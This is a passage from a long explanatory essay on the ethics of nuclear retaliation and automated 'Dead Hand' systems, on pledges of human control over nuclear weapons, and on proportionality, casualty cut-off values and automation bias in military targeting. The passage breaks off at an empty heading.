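*B* is the number of people retaliation would save if the attack is real, *R* is the number it would kill, and *H* is the number who would die in the enemy's response if the alarm is false. If *R* is 50 million and *H* is 100 million, retaliation has to save more than 51.5 million people when the probability *p* that the attack is real is 99%, and more than 50 million when it is 100%. Better warning systems could bring *p* closer to 1, but they would not show how many people retaliation would save.

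If a leader gives enemy civilians no weight, *R* drops out and retaliation at 99% certainty has to save only about a million people. The weight given to foreign lives matters far more here than the last percentage point of certainty about the attack.

Retaliation might save lives by destroying missiles the enemy had not yet fired, or by persuading the enemy to stop. It might also provoke another attack. Lewis stresses how little a president would know about these effects. The president would have reports of many explosions, but probably would not know their size, the wind direction or how many people would survive, and might not even know whether there was still a country to protect.

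Lewis concludes from this that real nuclear deterrence is not paradoxical. The paradox requires leaders to know that retaliation would be useless, which they could never know. They can honestly intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. He thinks this intention is frightening enough to deter, because even a careful strike on missile sites would destroy much else, and the enemy could not count on the leaders' restraint.

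This is the most convincing account of how a government could make nuclear threats without intending a massacre, but it supports much less retaliation than governments have planned for. Lewis says an all-out strike in reply to an all-out attack could only be vengeance, though he acknowledges that American planners had prepared "massive attack options". A limited strike is also hard to justify if we don't know what it would achieve, because we then have no reason to believe it would save more than 50 million people. Aiming at missile sites might mean that the civilian deaths were foreseen but not intended, but the doctrine of double effect would still require a benefit large enough to outweigh them.

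### Handing retaliation to a machine

If a president waits until the last moment to decide whether to retaliate, an enemy who expects the answer to be no may not be deterred. The American strategist Thomas Schelling suggested that a country could instead make a "threat that leaves something to chance". According to Weiner (2023), this solved the credibility problem once each superpower could destroy the other. Neither could plausibly threaten to choose its own destruction, but each could threaten to let a crisis get out of control.

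Automatic retaliation would be more certain. Kavka lists machines among the agents to which a country might hand over retaliation, and Lewis mentions automation as a way to deter without forming the intention to retaliate. Automation seems to remove the paradox, because no leader has to become vengeful and nobody has to order millions of deaths after the attack. The only human decision is to switch the machine on, which is favored by the comparison of 10 million expected deaths with 2 million.

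But the person who switches the machine on has already decided to retaliate, without knowing what the circumstances will be. On the same invented figures, there is a 1% chance that the machine will kill 100 million people to no purpose, and leaders who saw that it was pointless would be unable to stop it. The calculation also holds only if nothing but a real attack can trigger retaliation. If the machine launched whenever the warning system reported hundreds of missiles, and one such false alarm occurred per million nights, it would have about a 1% chance of starting a war by mistake within 30 years. With one false alarm every ten years, the chance would be 95%.

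The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still be active in some form. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

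This design was much safer than a machine that fires on warning. It needed evidence of an actual explosion, so the 1983 alarm would not have triggered it, and a person still had to launch the missiles. That person could have refused, so Perimeter did not fully solve the problem of credibility either. The Soviet government also kept it secret during the Cold War. The system could still reassure Soviet leaders that they did not need to rush to launch, but it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it, and could only add retaliation if that enemy attacked.

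In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that an aggressor could use such a system too. They tested this in three survey experiments set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other an artificial intelligence system launches automatically when it detects the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

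| | Citizens, September 2023 | Citizens, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | one | one | both, in random order |
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem more likely if NATO acted? | yes, by 12 percentage points | yes | no, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for NATO action? | yes | no statistically significant effect | yes, by about 9 points |
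| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | yes, by 13 points | yes | no statistically significant effect |

In the first survey, 20% of citizens strongly opposed military action against the automated threat, compared with 10.9% against the ordinary one. The second survey dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision, which may be why the effect on support was weaker.

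Automation made the MPs less willing to act, even though it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst case, or that they might have found backing down easier to justify to the public. Either explanation is possible, but survey answers are only a rough guide to what governments would do in a war. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might also be unable to confirm that the machine was on.

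If the effect is real, it weakens the case for automation. The calculation favoured a machine for a defender trying to prevent an attack, but here the machine helps a country keep territory it has seized. A government that automates its own threats to save lives also has to count the lives at risk if its rivals do the same.

### Pledges of human control

By late 2026 several nuclear powers had promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but the promises were loose. In November 2024 China joined the United States in declaring that people must stay in control of nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described this to War on the Rocks (2026) as a valuable first step. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Britain and France have also made some public commitment, but Russia has not.

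In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, wrote in September that there was a growing international consensus against letting machines replace human judgment in nuclear launches. But governments had not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold each other to account, and the nuclear powers had held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. He called on the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one.

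Armed forces can use artificial intelligence in the work that leads up to a launch decision. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. However, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that artificial intelligence was now integral to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Kimball quotes this statement in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that leaders under stress may trust such analysis over their own judgment. Without an agreed definition of human control, a president who had a few minutes to approve whatever a computer recommended might still count as in control.

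## Can civilian lives and military advantage be weighed on one scale?

Most military decisions that endanger civilians concern a single bridge, depot or headquarters, and the law of war requires commanders to weigh each one. The proportionality rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States has never ratified the treaty, but lawyers widely regard the rule as binding on every state. Gillard (2018) calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial, but it is difficult to tell when harm is excessive.

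### The reasonable commander

The rule covers only foreseen harm. The same article separately forbids aiming at civilians, whatever the military advantage, so an attack like the one on Hiroshima would now be illegal without any weighing. For other attacks, the commander has to compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage. *Outcome Bias and Expertise* (Broude and Levy, 2019) points out that investigators may later consider only the information available when the commander decided. The lawfulness of a strike therefore doesn't depend on whether it unexpectedly killed 40 people or luckily killed nobody.

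The treaty does not specify how many deaths a given advantage can justify. Lawyers for the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, faced this problem when they reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. They found extreme cases easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Most other cases require comparing "unlike quantities and values". The lawyers could not say what values to give civilian lives and military advantage, what to include in the totals, what area and period to cover, or how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians.

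They suggested letting the "reasonable military commander", an imagined officer whose judgment serves as the legal standard, assign the values. They admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably assign different values, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. But they expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is limited to such cases. It requires the harm to be "clearly excessive", according to the legal magazine JUSTICE.

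Using a commander's judgment as the standard favours military advantage over civilian lives. Officers spend their careers learning what an enemy headquarters is worth, but nobody with similar authority represents the people who live next to it.

### What makes an advantage valuable

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) that military advantage has no value of its own. Capturing a hill matters only because it helps achieve the just aims of a war, such as repelling an invasion. A war might also end a recession or speed up medical research, but those benefits cannot help justify killing civilians. Hurka puts no such limit on harms, so economic damage still counts against a war.

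A simple way to write this account is

$$M = \Delta p \times V$$

where *M* is the value of a strike, Δ*p* is the amount by which it raises the chance of achieving the war's aims, and *V* is the value of achieving them. Suppose victory would save 10,000 people whom the invader would otherwise kill. A strike that raises the chance of victory by half a percentage point is then worth 50 lives, and one that raises it by five points is worth 500. This seems to put both sides of the comparison in the same unit, but few officers could say which of those two estimates was right. Countries also fight for territory and self-government, and someone would have to convert those into lives.

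Hurka also considers how much risk soldiers should take to spare civilians. A government may care more about its own soldiers than about foreigners, but it would be killing the enemy civilians and only failing to protect its soldiers. He suggests that these considerations roughly cancel out, so the government's soldiers and enemy civilians should count about equally.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause usually have no good to weigh against the harm they do, so almost any civilian death they cause is disproportionate. He also distinguishes harm to people responsible for an unjust threat from harm to bystanders. Defenders may kill many invaders to save one person, because the invaders have made themselves liable to attack, but they may not kill as many bystanders for the same purpose. The table for the invented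 rocket strike gave no weight to the launcher crew's lives. McMahan could accept that if the crew were fighting an unjust war, but not if they were defending their country.

The law applies the same rule to both sides. The ICTY lawyers thought that letting the "good" side break the law would be very unlikely to reduce suffering, and McMahan accepts, for practical reasons, that the law should treat both sides alike. A commander therefore has to value an advantage without asking whether the war is just, even though, on Hurka's account, the advantage gets its value from a just aim. Asking might not help much anyway. In *The Limited Reach of Ad Bellum Proportionality* (2025), the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman doubts that anyone can establish in advance whether a whole war will be disproportionate.

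### No common unit, or no ranking at all

Goods are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and incomparable if they cannot be ranked at all. People often rank things without a common unit, as when someone knows that a friend's wedding matters more than a free lunch. The proportionality rule requires only a judgment about whether the harm is excessive, so it can be applied without a common unit, but it still needs some way to compare lives with military advantage.

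Such comparisons seem possible at the extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", in which any amount of one good is worth more than any amount of another. Few people would accept the results if civilian lives trumped military advantage, or the reverse. In the first case, the farmer's presence would protect the ammunition dump. In the second, an army could bomb the refugee camp to stop the supply of socks.

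Suppose, in a case between those extremes, that a strike on an enemy headquarters would kill 100 people in the flats next door. After careful thought, an officer cannot say whether striking is better or worse than holding fire. If the two options were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better option, so a strike that killed 99 people would be better than holding fire. But the officer is just as undecided at 99, which suggests that the original options were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and some conclude from it that such options are incomparable.

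The American philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) reaches a different conclusion in *The possibility of parity*, where she argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and gives the example of choosing between careers in accounting and skydiving.

Chang supports this with a "chaining" argument. In the headquarters case, most people would rank a strike that kills one person above holding fire. Each additional death makes the strike worse but seems too small a change to make the two options incomparable, so a strike that kills 100 people must still be comparable with holding fire. If it is not better, worse or equal, the two must be on a par.

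Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's chaining argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but someone who keeps removing grains ends up with a single grain. If "comparable" is vague, the chain of strikes fails in the same way. If it is precise, one particular death could mark the boundary between comparable and incomparable, and Chang cannot rule this out without assuming what she wants to prove. The argument therefore does little to establish parity.

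The officer may also not know which option is better. Someone who cannot tell which of two distant mountains is taller will still be unsure after a climber puts a stone on one of them. An officer who does not know which option is better has a reason to look for more information or advice. But if the options really are on a par, more information of the same kind may not settle the choice, and either option may be permissible.

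Treating either option as permissible can have bad results over several decisions. Suppose the officer refuses a strike on Monday that would destroy a headquarters and kill 80 people, then on Tuesday orders one that destroys an equally important headquarters and kills 120. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, but reversing both would still have destroyed one headquarters and killed 40 fewer people. So even if there is no correct exchange rate, an army has a reason to choose one and keep to it.

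### Ranking civilian deaths without a full scale

Some international lawyers argue that a partial ranking can guide commanders even without an exchange rate between lives and military advantage. They want children's deaths to count for more than adults', because the law of war already gives children special protection and many soldiers treat harm to them as worse. If attacking a house with six adults inside would be excessive, attacking it with six children inside would be excessive too. If attacking it with the adults inside would be lawful, the army would need a larger advantage to justify attacking it with the children inside, though the ranking does not determine how much larger.

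The same method can extend any settled verdict to other cases. If killing 100 people to destroy a small air base is excessive, so is killing 150 people to destroy it, or killing 100 to destroy something less important. But we can't infer from that verdict whether killing 60 would be excessive. Similarly, ranking children above adults doesn't settle whether an officer should endanger four children or ten adults. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli army, asked whether one dead child equals one dead adult or five, and said he needed numbers to instruct soldiers.

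Many lawyers think every civilian life should count the same, and fear that giving more weight to children will lead someone to give less weight to the old. Supporters of extra protection for children reply that it does not reduce the protection of other civilians, which is true when the choice is between attacking and holding fire. But if an army can attack from either of two directions, a rule that protects the children on one side may increase the danger to the adults on the other.

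Soldiers also have to recognise children. In 2010, analysts watching a convoy in Afghanistan through an American drone's cameras reported a child or two, then changed the description to "adolescents". One analyst used that word for ages 7 to 13 and another for ages 9 to 14. American helicopters then attacked the convoy, killing at least 16 people. A military investigation found that everyone in the convoy was a civilian.

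### Do trained people share an exchange rate?

The reasonable commander is a useful standard only if reasonable commanders roughly agree. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested for such agreement among 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the ethics or law of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

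*Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes two scenarios in which country B has unjustly invaded country A to annex part of its territory, and the war has lasted two weeks. In one, A can bomb B's main headquarters, which would seriously damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, the target is a fairly small air base, and B has two more. Both targets are next to densely populated areas, and the opportunity to attack will probably be gone the next day. The researchers told participants that A could not gain the same advantage with a less harmful attack.

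Participants could allow an attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or say they had no reasoned answer. Academics and officers mostly named a number, while the public divided fairly evenly among the first three options. The table covers only people who named a number. For the headquarters, those were 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public.

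| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median limit | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths | 50 to 500 | 50 deaths | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 deaths | 30 to 200 | 50 deaths | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 deaths | 10 to 100 | 40 deaths | 12 to 100 |

Even among the middle half of the academics, the highest limit for the headquarters was ten times the lowest. A few people in each group named enormous numbers, which raised the officers' average limit for the headquarters to over 11,000 deaths, although their median was 50.

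American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their foreign counterparts and to disagree more among themselves. An academic's field and an officer's combat experience made little difference. When American officers considered the headquarters, the range of the middle half of their answers was more than five times the median. Foreign academics agreed most closely about the headquarters, but even their range was slightly larger than their median.

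Training still seems to have helped in some ways. On average, individual academics and officers accepted significantly more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires, but the public did not. The researchers also tested whether irrelevant details affected participants' answers by telling some to expect about 30 deaths or changing the order of the scenarios. The figure of 30 influenced the academics and the public, and the order influenced the academics. The researchers found neither effect among the officers.

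The experts would also agree about some strikes. Among those who named a number, at least three-quarters of the academics and officers would allow an attack on the headquarters if it was expected to kill 30 people. At least three-quarters of every group would forbid it if it was expected to kill 1,000. At 100 deaths, at least half of the academics would allow the attack, while at least half of the officers would forbid it. The ICTY lawyers were therefore right to expect agreement in clear cases, but the rule gives civilians little reliable protection in the wide range between them.

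Some of this disagreement may be about facts. In a response published with the study by Statman and colleagues, the Israeli legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests that participants estimated the military advantage differently, since the scenarios did not say how much the attack would improve A's chance of winning. In the invented example where victory saves 10,000 people, an estimate of half a percentage point leads to a limit of 50 deaths, and an estimate of five points leads to a limit of 500. That is the same spread as the middle half of the academics' answers. The study therefore can't separate moral disagreement from different guesses about the war. Real commanders know more about their targets, but they also have to guess how much destroying one will affect the war.

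An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), tested how changing the facts of a case affected legal experts' responses. It surveyed 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics, about half of them law graduates studying for a master's degree. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan for a targeted killing, a military operation to kill particular suspected terrorists.

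Moving the suspects' car out of a built-up area made the experts about 24 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportionate. Saying that the aim was to prevent an attack rather than punish the suspects raised approval by 20 points. But telling the experts that the attack would be severe had no measurable effect, even though severity would count heavily in an outcome-based calculation. The researchers warn that the wording or the sample size might explain the lack of a measurable effect.

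The experts' politics had a larger effect. Hawks on the Arab-Israeli conflict called the plan proportionate 91% of the time, compared with 78% for people in the centre and 52% for doves. Changing the facts shifted hawks' and doves' judgments by similar amounts, which Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues take as evidence that incommensurability is a less serious problem in practice than it might seem. This supports the view that people can agree on which facts make a strike better or worse. But it does not show that they agree on how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and approval of a plan may depend heavily on who reviews it.

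Ordinary citizens may pay even less attention to the number of deaths. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock the Iranian government into surrender with a nuclear attack on a city, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the nuclear attack. When the expected number of civilian deaths was two million, 48% still preferred it. In both cases, about 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

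The number of Iranian civilians killed per American soldier saved had risen from 5 to 100. Anyone whose fixed limit lay between those ratios should have approved of the attack at the first but not at the second. The attack would also kill civilians deliberately, so many of the people who approved were not applying a rule against that either.

### Character, procedure or an agreed number

*In Bello Proportionality* (De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) concludes that experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character. This could be useful in training, because an officer who doesn't care about the residents may approve an excessive attack without thinking about them. But many conscientious officers presumably took part in the study, and the middle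 half of the limits given for the headquarters still ranged from 30 to 200 deaths. People living near a target also have no way to check whether the commander is humane.

Amichai Cohen, another Israeli legal scholar who responded to the study, recommends focusing on procedure. He wants armies to gather information about civilians, plan to reduce harm, and warn people unless a warning would defeat the operation. He also wants the best-informed person to make the decision and independent investigators to examine any civilian casualties. He notes that in the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had failed to take every precaution, and that no court has convicted anyone solely because the harm was excessive.

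Many of these steps can be checked by outsiders, and following them would improve some decisions. An officer required to look for less harmful options might think of telephoning the residents before the hypothetical rocket strike. But an army could follow every step and still kill 500 people to destroy a small air base. A careful procedure may not remove personal bias either. In the targeted-killing experiment, a four-question test led the experts to approve fewer plans, but it did not reduce the influence of their politics.

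Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman consider a default of holding fire in doubtful cases unless the country's existence is at stake. They acknowledge that holding fire can also lead to deaths, for example by leaving civilians exposed to enemy attacks. The exception for threats to a country's existence is as open to misuse as Walzer's supreme emergency exemption.

If intuition is unreliable, an army could instead set an explicit rate for converting military value into permitted civilian deaths. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes this rate as a coefficient and says that nobody can say what it should be. An army might still benefit from choosing one. As the two headquarters decisions on Monday and Tuesday showed, commanders who all used the same rate could destroy equally valuable targets with fewer civilian deaths than if each followed their own intuition.

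Kremnitzer suggests two ways to make such a number less arbitrary. Where possible, planners could express the expected military advantage as lives saved on both sides. They could also ask how many of their own civilians they would accept losing if the enemy attacked a similar target for a similar advantage. An officer who would accept 20 deaths at home and 200 abroad would then have to explain the difference.

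A shared number makes decisions more consistent, but if the number is wrong, it can lead to the same mistake in every decision. A government that cares little about foreign lives could set a very high limit on civilian deaths, and its commanders might then approve attacks they would otherwise have refused. The number could also influence people's judgment before they have considered the case, as the figure of 30 deaths did in the experiment. Some armed forces already use casualty cut-off values to decide who must approve a strike. Publishing these values would at least let people outside the armed forces challenge them, which they cannot do when a commander's limit is unstated.

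## What happens when armed forces set numbers for acceptable civilian deaths?

A limit on civilian deaths works only if someone can forecast how many civilians a strike will kill. The commander applying the limit usually has to trust that forecast, which may be based on a population table, a computer model or an old photograph. The American military faced a similar problem in Vietnam, where it tried to grade the condition of every village it could reach.

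### Grading the hamlets

In the Second World War, commanders could judge their progress by the territory they had captured. Vietnam had no clear front line, and Daddis (2009) explains in *No Sure Victory* that officers struggled to find another way to measure progress. He rejects the common story that they simply counted enemy dead. One of their official goals for 1966, for example, was to increase the share of South Vietnam's people living in secure areas.

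The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967 at the request of the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to track conditions in South Vietnam's hamlets. Every month the American adviser in each district graded each hamlet from A to E on its military, political, economic and social conditions. Hamlets that the communist Viet Cong controlled had a separate category. Staff in Saigon then entered the results into a computer.

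The army hired a contractor to find out whether the grades could be trusted. For the *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues sent Vietnamese university students to 106 hamlets, where they interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials. The researchers converted the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades. In the table, 1 means the two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

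| Compared with the advisers' grades | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs, on security | 0.53 |
| Hamlet chiefs, on development | 0.30 |
| Residents, overall | 0.07 |
| Residents, on harm from friendly military operations | 0.03 |
| Residents, on misconduct by friendly forces | −0.06 |

The advisers' overall grades were within one letter of the residents' in 69% of hamlets, barely more than the 67% expected by chance. The advisers' reports of whether their own side had hurt the villagers were almost unrelated to what the villagers said. The researchers left those answers out when they calculated each hamlet's average.

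Pool and colleagues found no evidence that officers inflated the figures to please their superiors, though critics often blame the system's failures on this. Grades did not drift upward during an adviser's tour, and only two of the 40 advisers reported pressure from South Vietnamese officials, which both said they had resisted. Advisers had an obvious reason to deny inflating their grades, though the interviews were anonymous. A simpler problem was that 22 of the 40 had no training in Vietnamese. Among the advisers whose grades could be checked, 14 of the 16 who knew some Vietnamese came close to the researchers' grades, compared with 6 of the 12 who knew none. These are small numbers, but they suggest that an honest adviser could easily misgrade a hamlet.

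The study still judged the system basically sound for following trends across a district or the country, but less reliable on particular conditions in a single hamlet. The students never visited the least secure hamlets, which were too dangerous. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used the system's data to show that killings of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, urged commanders in Afghanistan to adopt something similar because their own figures focused too much on the enemy.

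The mistake of trusting only what can be counted is now named after McNamara. Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* quotes Daniel Yankelovich's 1971 description of it, in which people first measure whatever is easy to measure, then disregard everything else, then presume it is unimportant, and finally say it "really doesn't exist".

The hamlet system fits this description only partly, because its form had a space for harm by friendly forces. The advisers filled it in, but their answers were nearly worthless. That may be worse than leaving the question off the form, since an officer in Saigon who saw an answer had less reason to ask the villagers.

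### Estimating the deaths from one strike

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the civilian harm a strike will cause. Under the American method, planners check whether they have identified the target correctly, whether civilians or protected buildings are within reach of the weapon's effects, and whether a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another time of day would spare them. If some civilians are still in danger, planners estimate how many will probably die and use that number to determine whether a more senior commander must approve the strike.

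For the number of deaths, planners use tables that give the usual density of people in each type of building by day and by night. A simplified version of the calculation is

$$C = \sum_j A_j\,d_j\,f_j$$

where *A* is the floor area of building *j* within reach of the weapon, *d* is the number of people per square metre, and *f* is the share of them the strike is expected to kill. The figures below are invented, for an enemy command post on an ordinary street.

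| Building nearby | Area within reach | People inside, day | People inside, night | Share killed | Deaths, day | Deaths, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 1,200 m² | 12 | 36 | 25% | 3 | 9 |
| Workshop | 400 m² | 16 | 0 | 50% | 8 | 0 |
| School | 800 m² | 80 | 0 | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **19** | **9** |

The estimate helps here, because a planner who had not thought about the workshop and the school can see from it that waiting until dark would halve the expected deaths.

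But the tables describe ordinary life, and people move during a war. Suppose 160 people who have fled fighting elsewhere are sleeping in the school. At the same 10% death rate, 16 of them would die, and the correct forecast for the night strike would be 25 deaths instead of 9. Planners would have to know about these families to correct the forecast, because a more careful blast calculation would still leave them out.

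Estimates also often leave out secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition or fuel stored at the target, and the effects of losing water, power or medical care. If the strike on the command post also cut the power to a pumping station that served 50,000 people, and one in 2,000 of them died from dirty water, that would add 25 deaths. These deaths would occur over several weeks in other parts of the city, and it would be hard to prove that the strike caused any particular one. But if the planners knew what the power line supplied, these deaths would be just as foreseeable as those in the flats.

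### Thirty civilians

A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs approval from a higher commander. Marc Garlasco, who worked on the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders, later said publicly that the number was 30 during the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which is the best-known example. Commanders could approve a strike expected to kill up to 29 civilians, but a higher estimate had to go to the defence secretary or the president.

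In *Off Target*, its 2003 report on the invasion, Human Rights Watch found that all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders missed their intended targets but killed dozens of civilians. The cut-off could not have prevented this, because it capped the acceptable number of civilian deaths without setting a minimum for a strike's military value. If the intelligence on where a leader was sleeping was nearly always wrong, a strike had almost no military value and even five deaths were too many.

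The American military formally adopted cut-off values in 2011. Defense Daily reports that they became common in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where targeting staff were supposed to consider the value of the target, how built-up the area was and what stood nearby. Some were set at zero, which still allowed civilian deaths if a senior officer accepted them. The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018 with little publicity, and officials later discussed whether to bring them back.

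The American law professor Geoffrey Corn defends cut-offs on the ground that they only determine who must approve a strike. A strike expected to kill three people can still be unlawful if the target is trivial, and one expected to kill 40 can be lawful if the target is important enough. In *Geoffrey Corn Weighs in On Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a comment on an Army manual, he says that commanders may adjust doctrine but know they cannot adjust their legal duties. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) rejects the charge that using a cut-off is a war crime, arguing that the statute of the International Criminal Court requires a guilty state of mind.

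Corn is right about what a cut-off means, and sending the worst cases to someone more senior is sensible. Critics worry more about how the cut-off affects the officers who work under it. An officer who sees the same limit every day may come to treat it as the number of deaths the army considers acceptable, and may stop looking for ways to reduce the harm. In the invented rocket strike, a telephone call would have reduced the deaths among residents from six to one. Under a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill six needs no special approval, so nothing in the procedure would prompt anyone to suggest the call.

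A cut-off can also encourage restraint. A planner who estimates 12 civilian deaths can avoid a long wait for approval by choosing a smaller bomb that lowers the estimate to 9, below the cut-off. But the planner can avoid the same wait by assuming that a few of the residents will be out. An army could compare forecasts with actual deaths to check whether planners were making their estimates too low. If they were, many estimates would fall just below the cut-off, and those strikes would kill more people than forecast.

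### The limits reported in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly set much higher limits on civilian deaths than before. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on the day of the attack let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. An April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, reported a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and said that Israeli commanders had several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one senior Hamas commander.

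The military told *The New York Times* that its rules had changed after the attack but its forces had consistently followed the law. It told *+972* that it assessed each target individually and did not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm was excessive. It also denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants, and described Lavender, the system at the centre of the investigation, as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

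Corn's defence applies here too, at least on paper, because an order about who may approve a strike does not make every strike below the limit lawful. But a limit for a whole class of targets works much like an exchange rate. If officers can routinely accept 20 civilian deaths for any fighter, they have little need to ask what killing a particular one would achieve.

A limit on the civilian deaths expected from each strike doesn't cap the total, which also depends on the number of strikes. Arab News reports that software helped Israeli analysts go from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. Hypothetically, if the military struck 100 targets in a day and expected each strike to kill 20 civilians, the expected total would be 2,000 deaths, without any strike exceeding its limit. According to *The New York Times*, the military did set a daily limit of 500 civilians endangered,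 but dropped it two days later.

Even a strict limit would have depended on a rough forecast. *+972* reported that, if the army believed half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, its software would count a house that normally held ten people as holding five. If five of ten such families had left and the other five had stayed, the software's total of 50 people would be correct, but its count for every house would be wrong. An officer with a limit of seven civilian deaths per strike could then approve strikes on all ten houses, and five of those strikes would each kill ten people.

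### Do people follow the number?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring, the influence of a starting number on later judgments. They spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

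Professional training doesn't always stop an arbitrary number from influencing a decision. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for an invented shoplifter. Those who rolled a three gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine gave about eight, although the roll was obviously irrelevant to the case.

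The most direct evidence on military judgments is more reassuring. The suggested figure of 30 deaths had no detectable effect on the officers whom Statman and colleagues surveyed, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' worry. However, a figure in a researcher's questionnaire lacks the authority of a cut-off that an officer's own superiors set and that applies day after day.

Software adds another problem, automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students with only the instruments missed 3% of them. Everyone could see the same dials, but the students with the aid had apparently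 stopped checking them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to make such mistakes. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some participants received advice attributed to a human analyst or to an artificial intelligence system, and they could then change their answers.

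In the study, people with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at spotting the software's errors than no course. The participants were ordinary adults who had nothing to lose by being wrong, so the study can't show how large the effect would be in a targeting cell.

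### A school in Minab

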